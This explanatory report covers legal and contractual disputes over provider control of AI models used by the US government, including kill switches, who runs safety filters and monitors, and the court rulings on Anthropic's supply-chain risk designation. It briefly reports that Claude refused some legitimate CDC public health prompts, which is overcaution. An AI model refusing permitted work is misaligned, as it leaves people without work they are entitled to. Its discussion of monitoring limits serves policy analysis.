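Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told the appeals court in Washington in April that it had no "kill switch". Anthropic had a strong interest in saying so, because the government was arguing that it might use one, but the government later conceded the point.

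OpenAI reached its own agreement the day after Anthropic publicly refused, and argued that its limits were more enforceable because it would run the filters itself. It criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies. It also argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which a cloud-only agreement does not allow, and said its security-cleared staff would remain involved. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", with restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

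| | Claude Gov, as the court describes it | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the safety filters | The Department's side runs a monitor that cannot block requests | OpenAI |
| Whether the provider can check how the Department uses the model | No | Yes |
| What the provider can do about a breach | Rely on the contract | Terminate the contract and stop serving the model |

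Nobody outside the arrangement has published evidence of how well OpenAI's controls work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called them "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained, though OpenAI had just won the business his company was losing. The argument about weapons is also incomplete, because a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle consult a model in the cloud. OpenAI would then have to recognise that use from the requests it received.

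### The customer's objection to remote control

Customers can be alarmed by the same control that reassures a provider. The Department claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* takes this concern seriously because an AI system, unlike a rifle or a truck, may keep needing updates and help from its maker after delivery. Elected governments are also reluctant to let a private company decide which lawful missions its product will support.

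The California court found no evidence for the specific accusation and ruled in August 2026 that the supply chain designation was unlawful. A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority thought Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

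The court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk even though the company had no access to its model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the statute required hostile or deceptive conduct. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

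If the ruling stands, it affects most of the protections a provider might install on a US government server. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review think that the power to cut off a customer for non-payment, or to send software updates, could now justify a designation. A lease that lapses without renewal lets the provider cut off a customer who hasn't paid, and a key service that accepts only the newest filter gives the provider something close to the power to send updates.

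Businesses have a similar worry about hosted models. DoControl, writing about a shutdown of Anthropic's Fable model, warns of the "platform risk" that a model might go offline at 90 minutes' notice. DoControl is a vendor and so not neutral, but European rules on operational resilience already require banks to have an exit plan for technology suppliers that support critical functions.

Safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but a filter that checks only the text of a question cannot always identify who sent it.

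The two sides could narrow the disagreement with a contract that lets the provider stop the model only for listed reasons, such as non-payment or proven theft, and only after written notice. An independent company could hold a spare key and release it if the provider went bankrupt. In March 2026, Anthropic offered the Department a clause stating that its licence gave it no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), but the negotiations failed.

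Each concession to the customer weakens the provider's control. Guaranteeing the bank 90 days' notice before any shutdown would give it time to install a replacement, but would also let it keep using the model during that time even if it had removed the filter. The provider would therefore want an exception for serious breaches, and the bank would want someone other than the provider to decide whether one had occurred.
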